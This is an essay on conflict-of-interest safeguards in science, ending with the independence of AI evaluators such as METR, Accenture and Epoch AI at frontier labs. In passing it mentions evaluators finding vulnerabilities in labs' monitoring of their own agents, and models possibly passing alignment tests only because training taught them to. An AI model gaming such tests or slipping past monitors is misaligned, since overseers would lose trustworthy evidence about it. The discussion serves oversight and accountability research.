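A firewall lets an interested party pay for research without choosing the researchers or controlling the results. The Health Effects Institute in Boston, founded in 1980 to study the effects of vehicle pollution, is probably the best-known example. Its core funding comes in roughly equal parts from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and from the makers of cars and engines. One committee of outside scientists selects the studies. Another, which has no part in the selection, reviews the results, and the institute publishes them regardless of which funder they favor.

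The institute's hardest test concerned two studies of fine particles, which are small enough to travel deep into the lungs. edie's *New study confirms health risks from smaller particulates* describes both. The Harvard Six Cities study, published in 1993, followed more than 8,000 adults for up to 16 years. In 1995 the American Cancer Society published a seven-year study of 550,000 adults. Death rates were higher in the most polluted places than in the least polluted, by 26% in the Harvard study and 17% in the American Cancer Society study.

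When the EPA used these studies to justify strict new limits in 1997, industry groups and members of Congress demanded the raw data. The Harvard team had promised participants confidentiality and would not publish their records, but it agreed to let the Health Effects Institute arrange an independent check. The institute chose a team led by Daniel Krewski, a Canadian statistician.

The Health Effects Institute published the team's report as *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society* (2000). According to the institute, the team first audited a sample of the original data and tried to reproduce the published numbers. The results then largely held up when the team tested them with different statistical models and different assumptions about other pollutants, climate, and social and economic conditions. The team's new findings were that better-educated people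 seemed to be at less risk and that sulphur dioxide was also associated with deaths.

Most of the people who had to act on the result accepted it. The EPA continued to rely on both studies, and a federal appeals court upheld the limits on fine particles in 2002. Car makers kept funding the institute, even though the findings strengthened the case for cleaner exhausts.

Others kept disputing the evidence. Arnett (2010) called the associations weak in *The EPA's Fine Particulate Matter PM2.5 Standards Lung Disease and Mortality*, a paper for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. He argued that the limits had cost at least $70 billion a year without benefiting public health. Lepeule (2012), in *Chronic Exposure to Fine Particles and Mortality*, describes more technical objections from the statistician Suresh Moolgavkar. Moolgavkar doubted that the usual model adjusted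 properly for other influences on death rates and that risk rose in a straight line with pollution. He also pointed out that there were few data from places with clean air. Researchers could respond to these objections with more data, and Lepeule's follow-up of the six cities to 2009 still found the link.

The accusation of "secret science" was harder to answer. In August 2013, thirteen years after Krewski's team audited the records, the House science committee authorised a subpoena for the data. Scott Pruitt raised the issue again as head of the EPA, according to Harvard Magazine's *Air quality’s critical impact on U.S. mortality rates*. By then, Harvard researchers had turned to Medicare records, a much larger and more public source, and found that fine particles raised death rates even at levels below the legal limit. The firewall allowed people to rely on the Six Cities study without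 seeing the data, but it could not satisfy critics who wanted to see the data themselves or wanted a reason to ignore the study.

The Health Effects Institute has also published corrections that weakened the case for regulation. In 2002 researchers at Johns Hopkins University and Health Canada found a problem in the statistical model behind most studies of daily pollution and deaths, including a large one that the institute had funded. The institute then published a revised analysis of its own study and of others that the EPA had selected. The corrected estimates were lower, but they still showed a link between pollution and deaths. Publishing them is evidence against the suspicion that the institute leans towards the EPA.

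Other industries have set up research bodies that resemble the Health Effects Institute but lack a real firewall. The cigarette companies' research council called itself independent, but the companies' lawyers picked a separate set of "special projects" for it to fund. *Alcohol industry involvement in science* reviews what alcohol researchers think of such bodies. One researcher, Room, complains that the industry presents itself as a nonprofit scientific group or as a neutral broker between public and private interests. Another, Raw, says the danger of working with it is "not being quite sure whose agenda you are working to". The Health Effects Institute has an advantage over these bodies because its two main funders often want opposite findings, so each has a reason to notice if the other interferes.

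### Britain's gambling levy

A government can also make an industry pay into a common fund and let a public body spend the money. Until 2025, gambling companies in Britain decided how much to give for research, prevention and treatment, and chose the recipients from an approved list. Some gave as little as £1. Since April 2025, they have had to pay a levy of 0.1% to 1.1% of the money they keep after paying out winnings, with online companies paying the highest rate. The government expected the levy to raise around £100 million a year and set aside a fifth of this for research, which is mainly the responsibility of UK Research and Innovation, the national research funder.

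Individual companies can no longer punish researchers by withdrawing money or reward them with larger grants. The industry as a whole still has some influence, because the research budget rises and falls with its takings, but a single grant holder has little reason to care about that. The effects of past favouritism may last longer, because Britain's funder could repeat the mistake of the neutral agency in Holman and Bruner's model by giving the most money to researchers who did best under the voluntary system.

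The levy is too new for anyone to know whether it has improved gambling research or increased people's trust in it. The strongest argument for it so far is that it removes some opportunities for influence that have caused trouble elsewhere.

### Recusal at the climate panel

Recusal keeps someone with a conflict of interest out of a particular decision while letting them stay in the field. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for the world's governments, had no general conflict of interest policy before 2010. That year it faced criticism over a false claim that Himalayan glaciers might vanish by 2035 and over its chairman's advisory work for companies, though an audit found no sign that he had profited personally. The United Nations and the panel asked the InterAcademy Council, which represented national science academies, for a review. The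 council recommended a strict policy for everyone from the panel's leaders to its authors, and the panel adopted one in 2011.

Under the policy, candidates declare their interests before they take up a role and update the declaration later. Anyone with a conflict must resolve it, for instance by giving up the interest or stepping back from the decision. The panel may keep a conflicted person whose contribution is unique if it can manage the conflict and makes it public. A strongly held opinion counts as a bias, not a conflict in itself, and the panel must deal with it by choosing authors with a balance of views.

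A dispute in 2011 shows why money should not be the only concern. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change publicised its report on renewable energy by claiming that renewables could supply close to 80% of the world's energy by 2050. That figure came from a scenario whose lead author, Sven Teske, worked for Greenpeace and was also an author of the panel's report. Teske had no shares at stake, but he was on a team assessing his own work. He could have recused himself from judging that scenario and still contributed to the rest of the report.

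Nobody seems to have checked whether the panel's reports became more accurate after the policy. Drug regulation offers a little evidence on what recusal might change. Peter Lurie and colleagues (2006) studied votes by the US Food and Drug Administration's advisory committees and found that excluding members with conflicts of interest would usually have made the votes somewhat less favourable to the drug under discussion, but would not have reversed any majority.

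The policy's effect on trust is just as hard to assess, because there is no figure from before 2010 to compare with the Annenberg surveys. The policy may have helped or done nothing. It didn't end the political disagreement over climate scientists, which was still wide in 2023.

### Journals that refuse tobacco money

Some journals now refuse to publish research funded by tobacco companies rather than try to manage the conflict of interest. *PLoS Medicine* adopted this rule in 2010, and the *BMJ* and several of its sister journals followed in 2013. Ten years earlier, the *BMJ* had published a study, partly funded by the tobacco industry, that found little or no harm from passive smoking. Its editor at the time defended the decision against furious criticism.

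Bans on tobacco-funded research keep sponsors from benefiting from the journals' reputations, but they exclude good work along with bad. A ban would have kept out Wilhelm Hueper's correct findings on asbestos if he had submitted them with the cigarette companies' support. Companies can also publish elsewhere. There is no good evidence that these bans have made the literature on smoking more accurate or raised trust in it.

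Medicine loses little from the ban on tobacco-funded research, because other funders pay for plenty of research on smoking and the cigarette companies have a long record of deception. A similar ban would do far more harm in a field where companies control the material researchers need to study, as frontier labs do with their newest models.

### Do safeguards repair trust in research with companies?

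Companies often partner with universities or charities on research, partly to make it more credible. Besley, McCright and colleagues (2017), in *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships*, tested whether this works. They told 526 Americans about a planned study of whether small amounts of trans fats in food are harmful. The study's partners were some combination of the food company Kellogg's, Purdue University, a government health agency and the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning nonprofit. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how fair they expected the research to be.

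Including Kellogg's lowered the rating by 0.92 points on average, and including the nonprofit raised it by 0.41. The university and the agency made no reliable difference. The partnership of Kellogg's with all three other partners scored 4.56, lower than every partnership without Kellogg's. In a second experiment, about genetically modified grain, Kellogg's lowered the rating by 0.73. When Besley and colleagues asked another group to explain their opinions, 69% of those who had read about a partnership with Kellogg's called the company a problem. Only 30% thought its partners might keep it in check.

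A follow-up, *Conflict of Interest Mitigation Procedures May Have Little Influence*, tested safeguards. Participants who read that an agreement would keep the funders at arm's length from the researchers gave a fairness rating 0.42 points higher. An independent advisory board raised the rating by 0.28 points. A promise to publish all the data raised it by 0.17, which could be due to chance. Including the company lowered the rating by 0.96 to 1.27 points, depending on its partners, so even the arm's-length agreement offset less than half of that loss.

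In the second experiment of the follow-up, two or three safeguards together did no better than one. The highest rating for any partnership between the university and the company was 5.20, while partnerships between the university and the nonprofit never scored below 5.51, whatever safeguards they had.

These experiments probably understate what a well-run safeguard can do. Participants read a short description of an imaginary project, which in the follow-up also mentioned that critics had complained about conflicts of interest in earlier research. They had no way to know whether the arm's-length agreement would hold. A safeguard with a long public record might reassure them more, though nobody has tested that. The evidence so far suggests that when a company is involved in research, people judge the work mostly by that involvement and give only a little credit for safeguards.

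### What the successful cases have in common

None of these safeguards has clearly restored public trust in a science that had lost it. They worked best with smaller groups that had a practical reason to care whether the research was right, such as the regulators who had to set a limit on fine particles. An AI company or research group that adopts a safeguard should therefore hope to persuade governments and other researchers before voters.

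When a safeguard worked, the interested party either gave up its interest or lost control of a decision that could have biased the result. Researchers who register a trial can't quietly switch to a more favorable outcome. The car makers could not choose Krewski's team or suppress its report. In Sah and Loewenstein's game, disclosure helped because it led advisers to turn down the payment. The ICMJE's form and Open Payments don't remove the payments or change who makes the decisions, which may be why they have achieved less.

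The rules also need someone to enforce them. Many researchers register their trials because leading journals would otherwise reject them. For years, British gambling companies' contributions to research were voluntary, and some companies gave £1. Outsiders also need a way to check the work, either by comparing a paper with its registry entry or by auditing the original records, as Krewski's team did.

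Finally, it helps to set up the safeguard before the dispute starts. The Health Effects Institute had existed for 17 years when the EPA adopted its limits on fine particles in 1997, and both the EPA and the car makers it regulates were already funding the institute. If either had founded it that year to settle the dispute, the other would have had good reason to reject whatever it found.

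## How independent are the evaluators and expert panels that assess AI risk?

The Health Effects Institute settled who would pay for it and who would choose its studies long before anyone disputed its findings. AI's evaluators are still negotiating both, often with the companies they evaluate. Third-party evaluators are organisations outside a frontier lab that test its models or review its safety practices. The best known is METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies whether the developers of advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them. In 2026 METR tested new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release, looked for weaknesses in both companies' monitoring of their own agents, and investigated the break-in at Hugging Face.

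### What METR accepts and refuses

METR gets most of its money from donations. It says that it has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations that frontier lab employees make or direct. Its supporters include Schmidt Sciences, Longview Philanthropy, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Britain's AI Security Institute and people from the trading firm Jane Street. Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund has also recommended grants to it. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office, which oversees the most powerful models under the EU's AI Act. On its *Updates* page, METR reports about $71 million in new commitments in the six months to August 2026.

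The rule about employees' donations will matter more now that Anthropic's staff are about to become some of the field's largest donors. Other evaluators do accept such donations. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports that 32% of the nonprofit's 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and another 6% from those of OpenAI employees. The donations came with no restrictions, and Transluce bars anyone with a significant financial interest in a developer from evaluating that developer's systems. But an organisation that gets about a third of its income from one company's staff could lose a lot of money if it lost their goodwill.

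Apollo Research, another evaluator, takes a different view of payment, arguing in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should be fairly compensated for their work, as they are in larger and older industries. METR avoids depending on the labs for money by relying on donors, but some of the field's biggest donors own Anthropic shares. So far, nobody has offered AI evaluators a large source of funding with no stake in the results.

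METR accepts free tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge for the use of their models. It needs some of them to test the models, which is no more improper than a magazine borrowing a car to review it. But METR also uses free tokens for its own research and engineering. It would otherwise have to buy those tokens, so they are a subsidy from the companies it assesses, and METR describes the amount as significant.

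METR's conflict of interest policy applies to ties that none of these rules cover. METR promises to reduce conflicts where possible and to disclose, in the relevant report, any that remain.

### Marriages, shared offices and revocable access

When Dario Amodei called for embedded evaluators in September 2026, he named METR as an example and compared such evaluators to the supervisors governments place inside banks. Four days later, Gyges (2026) answered "No" to the question in the title of *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*

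Gyges's first and most serious objection to METR concerns friendships. METR had disclosed that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it worked out of Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some lab staff. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would generally have to step aside. Gyges thinks METR would probably fail that standard, and suggests that it hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest in public.

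*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports two ties between evaluators and AI companies. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation and who founded the research centre from which METR split off in 2023. An Anthropic employee had also just left the company to work at METR.

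METR's spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. That is a good answer, but we can't tell from the date he joined whether anyone discussed the appointment with him during the investigation. On the movement of staff, AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and that people from the labs are well suited to judging what models can do. They are probably right, and this explains why the conflicts are common, but it doesn't make them less serious.

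Gyges also notes that METR's parent organisation had received grants from Open Philanthropy, that several prominent METR employees used to work there, and that METR recently received $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects a tacit understanding that the money would end up at METR, but acknowledges there is no proof. Even if the suspicion is right, $10 million is only about a seventh of what METR raised in those six months of 2026, so a donor who gave that much could hurt METR by leaving but couldn't force it to close.

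The complaint about staffing is harder to answer. Anthropic has thousands of employees, while METR has told the press that it has about 35. METR's website now lists 27 technical staff, which is more than Gyges seems to have expected, but those staff also have to monitor OpenAI and do their own research.

Revocable access may be the most important of these problems, although Gyges puts it last and treats it as the least. METR can handle a conflict of interest arising from a marriage by keeping one person off a project, but it has no similar remedy for Anthropic's power to withdraw its access. METR therefore has a reason to avoid upsetting the company in every report, as would an evaluator with no friends at Anthropic and no donors in common with it.

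METR's record suggests that this pressure hasn't silenced it. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 did not adequately support its conclusion about the danger from AI that automates research. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report, and published both its original review and one updated to allow for the planned changes. In March, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking parts of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic then gave METR more access. In October, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee reported new vulnerabilities at OpenAI, and OpenAI signed an agreement with METR the next month.

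But a company may well be grateful to learn about a security flaw. We would learn more about METR's independence from a report that threatened to delay a valuable product.

METR has described its role more modestly than Amodei did. It said years ago that its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude were informal pilots and that nobody should call them audits. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal opinion, similarly argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing", because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. When a model does well on an alignment test, it is hard to tell whether its training just taught it to pass.

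AI evaluators probably need stricter rules on independence than accountants do, but at present they have looser ones. An accountant can compare a company's books with a long set of rules, while an AI evaluator has to rely much more on judgment, so a conflict of interest can do more damage.

### Anthropic's terms for embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is a third party whose staff work inside a frontier lab with nearly the same access as employees. Bak-Coleman traces the idea to the resident inspectors at American nuclear power plants. Those inspectors work for a government regulator, so a plant's owner cannot remove them.

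Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in September that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies privately wanted a good deal of control over publication. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having lab employees observe the evaluators and stopping people embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time.

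Having a colleague sit in when evaluators interview engineers, and limiting each evaluator to one lab, would protect secrets but reduce evaluators' independence. An engineer is less likely to tell an evaluator about cut corners in front of a colleague. An evaluator who can work at only one lab has fewer systems to compare and more to lose by displeasing that lab.

Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced its terms in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees had moved into its offices. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that they work on company equipment and can use internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic gave up any veto over their conclusions but kept the right to require redactions. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio,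 a biosecurity nonprofit, and had begun talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

Anthropic also said that independent evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate, or depend on it financially or operationally. METR seems to meet the financial conditions, but a team that uses Anthropic's laptops, desks and internal software seems to depend on Anthropic operationally. Any embedded evaluator would have this problem.

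Accenture's independence is more doubtful. In September Anthropic chose the consulting firm as its first embedded evaluator, and Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work. This includes assessing whether models are aligned, testing safeguards and red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in building this capacity over five years. It acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

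For now, Anthropic pays Accenture directly to evaluate its safety. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding and is paying only because neither exists. She also points out that Accenture uses Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, on a larger scale than any other customer.

On paper, Accenture can easily afford to offend Anthropic. Even if it received all of Anthropic's $1 billion, that would be about $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion.

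The history of accounting suggests that auditors can lose their independence even when a client provides little of their firm's revenue. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, cite the energy company Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, ignored signs of fraud. Enron paid Andersen $52 million in 2000, well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue. But the partners who handled the account and made the decisions depended on it far more than the firm did. Faculty's evaluators will likewise write the reports on Anthropic, and their jobs may depend on the contract even if Accenture's survival doesn't.

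OpenAI has moved more slowly. On November 16 it signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks all four are good choices and that their investigations will be valuable, but points out that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised on September 12. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's promise.

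### METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026

The first major result of METR's access to Anthropic appeared on November 5, two weeks before the company's shares began trading. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at the company for eleven weeks from August 12. The team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic gave METR free tokens but did not pay it.

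METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measure, an index that combines many benchmarks, had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

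Readers can't fully find out why METR settled on two. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on METR's judgment, which the public has to trust without seeing most of the key evidence.

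The Six Cities records were also confidential, but to protect the participants, and the car makers had no say in what the public saw. Anthropic, the company under assessment, decided for itself what to remove. Its reason may be genuine, since a rival would want to know how Anthropic sped up its research. But the same redaction could hide something embarrassing, and only Anthropic and METR would know.

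METR did negotiate some protection. It could disclose that Anthropic had used its right to redact and whether any finding depended heavily on the missing material, and its report includes a table of important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know at least roughly where the gaps are, whereas someone reading a drug company's published trials usually can't tell that others went unpublished.

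The best argument for this kind of access comes from METR's comparison of the public and private versions of an Anthropic report. In the public version, released in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled its pace. Anthropic was less certain in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just under two, and although the company thought this more likely too high than too low, it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR also calculated from the private version's figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

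Nobody outside the company could have noticed this without seeing both versions. It also bears on a safety rule, Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed that threshold.

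One of the evaluators on the assessment had been in talks with Anthropic about a job. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) drew attention to the talks, which METR itself had disclosed. The conflict is serious because a person who hopes to join a company has a reason to please it. METR's own policy uses the trust of reasonable outsiders as its test, and many of them would trust the assessment less after learning of the talks.

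It is harder to say which way the job talks would have biased the assessment. A finding that Anthropic was moving twice as fast went against what the company had told the public in August, but may have pleased investors in November. Most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment also held this view, so one person can't have produced the conclusion alone. METR could still have avoided the question by treating the job applicant as two American heart organisations treat panel members with a relevant company tie. Under their rules, which Bak-Coleman cites, such a member may join the discussion but may not vote on the recommendations the tie affects.

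### The AEF-1 standard

METR reported on its own independence using a checklist from AEF-1, a standard titled *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. The standard comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that includes METR and Transluce. According to METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025), its staff helped write the standard, so the evaluators set the criteria for judging their own independence.

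Bak-Coleman thinks the standard is full of loopholes. It is about 19 pages long, while the medical editors' policy on conflicts of interest is about one page. Nearly all of the standard's 39 references are about AI, and about a third are to the group's own work, so it makes almost no use of what medicine has learned.

Bak-Coleman's strongest criticism concerns section 2.4(5), which asks whether anyone working on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the company or a direct competitor. Someone who left the company last month, just finished a consulting job there, or has a job offer from it can answer no. The journal *PNAS*, by contrast, asks about the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman found real examples, including the economist Tom Cunningham, who moved from OpenAI to METR. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 covered OpenAI and credits Cunningham, but its checklist does not mention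 his earlier job.

The evaluator in job talks with Anthropic is another example, because METR could truthfully answer no to this question. But section 2.4 also requires an evaluator to have "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation", which on a plain reading covers a possible job, and METR did disclose it. The loophole is in the checklist more than in the standard as a whole. It still matters, because a less candid evaluator could answer every specific question correctly without revealing such a conflict to readers. Adding a question about the past four years and any job under discussion would fix this.

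Section 2.2 requires that the company being evaluated did not exercise "organizational or financial control" over the evaluator, but it doesn't rule out control by a competitor. Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, which agreed to assess OpenAI 19 months after Anthropic invested in it. He says that an investment isn't control, and clause 2.4(3) would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still has it. This gap seems less worrying. Goodfire announced the investment publicly, so OpenAI could have known about it when it chose Goodfire, and OpenAI is the company that would suffer from a bias towards Anthropic.

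For family members, the standard counts only shares that belong to a spouse, an equivalent partner or a dependant. Bak-Coleman points out that an evaluator could give his shares to his sister before assessing the company, and no question on the checklist would reveal it. The federal rules for American medical researchers also go no further than spouses and dependent children. But AI has more reason than most fields to include other relatives, because a brother and sister run one of the main companies. A question about shares could also miss a spouse who sits on a board.

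Bak-Coleman's two remaining criticisms describe problems that an evaluator can't easily fix. First, a company can influence today's evaluation by controlling access to the next one. Disclosure does little about this, because readers already know it and the evaluator can't give up its interest in future access without giving up the work. Second, the standard doesn't reveal donors' stakes in AI companies. Medical journals' forms have the same gap, but it matters more in AI, where most of the largest funders have had such a stake. Evaluators could ask their main donors each year what they own and publish the answers.

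Section 2.3 of AEF-1 partly makes up for the weak checklist by requiring evaluators to publish a conflict of interest policy and put it into practice. Transluce wrote its policy to meet that requirement and went beyond the checklist in places, for instance by promising to disclose money from a developer's immediate competitors. But the policies differ so much that the same standard covers both METR, which refuses money from lab employees, and Transluce, which got more than a third of its revenue from them. Readers of an AEF-1-compliant evaluation therefore still have to look up who paid the evaluator.

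### Epoch AI and FrontierMath

An earlier dispute shows how a late disclosure can discredit work that may have been sound. In November 2024, Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems that dozens of mathematicians had written to test AI. No model at the time could solve more than 2% of them. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved over 25%. Epoch AI revealed at about the same time that OpenAI had paid for the problems. Many of the mathematicians had not known about the payment, and OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions.

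After complaints in January 2025, Epoch AI's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, admitted that Epoch should have pushed harder for the right to tell contributors about OpenAI's funding. Its contract had prevented it from naming OpenAI until around the time of o3's launch. Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the FrontierMath problems. That was probably true, but people stop accepting a sponsor's verbal promises once they learn that the sponsorship was hidden.

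Epoch AI then published an account of what OpenAI owned and could see, and withheld the solutions to about fifty problems from OpenAI. A model trained on the solutions a company could see should do suspiciously worse on problems whose solutions were withheld. When OpenAI released o3 the following April, the model scored about 10% on Epoch AI's own test. This didn't prove that the original score was false, because the released model differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December, and Epoch AI used a newer set of problems.

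The hidden solutions are a small safeguard, but a better one than the disclosure, because OpenAI paid for the test but can't control the part that would expose cheating. Evaluators of dangerous abilities could do the same by withholding some of their tests from every lab.

### Expert panels

Panels that summarise the research can read published papers without a lab's permission, but their members often have to judge their own work or that of their friends, as Sven Teske did at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

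The International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, is the closest thing AI has to the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Governments commissioned it after a 2023 summit in Britain. About thirty countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD nominate experts to an advisory panel, and Britain's AI Security Institute provides the secretariat. Staff from AI companies have commented on drafts, but Bengio and the writers have the final say over the text, so neither governments nor companies can rewrite its conclusions.

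Bengio signed the extinction statement and in 2025 founded LawZero, a nonprofit that works on safer AI, with early support from Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy. The grants are a conflict of interest if the test is whether someone depends on a funder with a strong view. His convictions are a bias, which the climate panel's approach would balance by putting people with other opinions on the writing team. Because so many countries name advisers, the report probably has a wider range of views than any evaluator does, but Bengio has the final say on the text and is one of the people best known for worrying about AI.

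The UN set up a scientific panel of its own in 2025. Its forty members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest, and no more than two can share a nationality or an affiliation. This limit prevents any one company or university from dominating the panel, but a single donor could still fund members at several universities, so the panel would need to look at its members' funding as well as their employers.

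### Who should pay the evaluators, and who should let them in?

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the fullest plan for reform. It recommends that auditors disclose all financial relationships and that contracts use standard terms, so that a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor. Anyone moving between a lab and an auditor, in either direction, would face a cooling-off period. The paper also proposes an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the board that has inspected American accounting firms since the Enron scandal.

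Several of the contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would get more business from such a system. But the plan is stricter than the rules those organisations now follow. A cooling-off period would have kept METR's newest recruit from Anthropic away from audits of that company for a while, and made the job talks in the other direction pointless in the short run. Because the field is so small, the rule would sometimes exclude the person who understands a model best from auditing it.

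Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance for AI audits, and say an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest. They think the top two levels are not yet feasible, and place the best current practice at the lowest. So even an evaluator with no conflicts of interest would have to take some of what a lab said on trust.

Koivula and Tlaie propose that AI companies pay into a common fund that chooses and pays the assessors, so that no company could reward a friendly assessor. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million a year for companies spending $19 billion to $100 billion. Large American companies pay their financial auditors about as much. The fund would rotate assessors who work with a single company and give them a protected way to report interference.

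The companies can evidently afford the proposed contributions, because Anthropic's plans with Accenture imply that it will spend at least $200 million a year, four times the largest contribution in this proposal. They would mainly be giving up the choice of who examines them. One weakness of the proposal is that the fund would start inside the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own association. Another is that nothing would force the companies to pay much, just as nothing forced Britain's gambling companies to do so before the levy.

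A pooled fund also wouldn't help METR much, since it already takes no money from companies. METR needs a right of access that doesn't depend on a company's willingness. The White House Accord doesn't provide one, because the commitments are voluntary and the companies pick their own auditors or evaluators. The timetable is also odd, because the minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until the end of January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors.

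Illinois has gone further with a law passed in July 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first in the country to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Developers might still be able to replace an auditor they dislike with a more lenient one, but they could no longer go without one. The EU's AI Act comes closer to Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors because it allows the European Commission to evaluate a powerful model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and to demand the necessary access.

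The table compares the position of evaluators at frontier labs in December 2026 with the safeguards that other fields have tried.

| Safeguard | Status | What exists in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Present | METR and Transluce publish their rules and many of their ties, but the AEF-1 checklist misses recent jobs, job offers and donors' stakes |
| Recusal | Partial | Transluce bars people with significant financial interests, while METR's assessment of Anthropic included someone in job talks with the company |
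| Firewall | Partial | Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions, but it chooses its evaluators and can redact their evidence |
| Pooled funding | Absent | Koivula and Tlaie have proposed a fund, and Anthropic says it would prefer one to paying Accenture directly |
| Registration | Absent | No public registry requires labs and evaluators to enter their tests before running them |
| Legal right of access | Partial | The European Commission has one under the AI Act, and Illinois will require audits from 2028, but METR and Accenture work at Anthropic by invitation |
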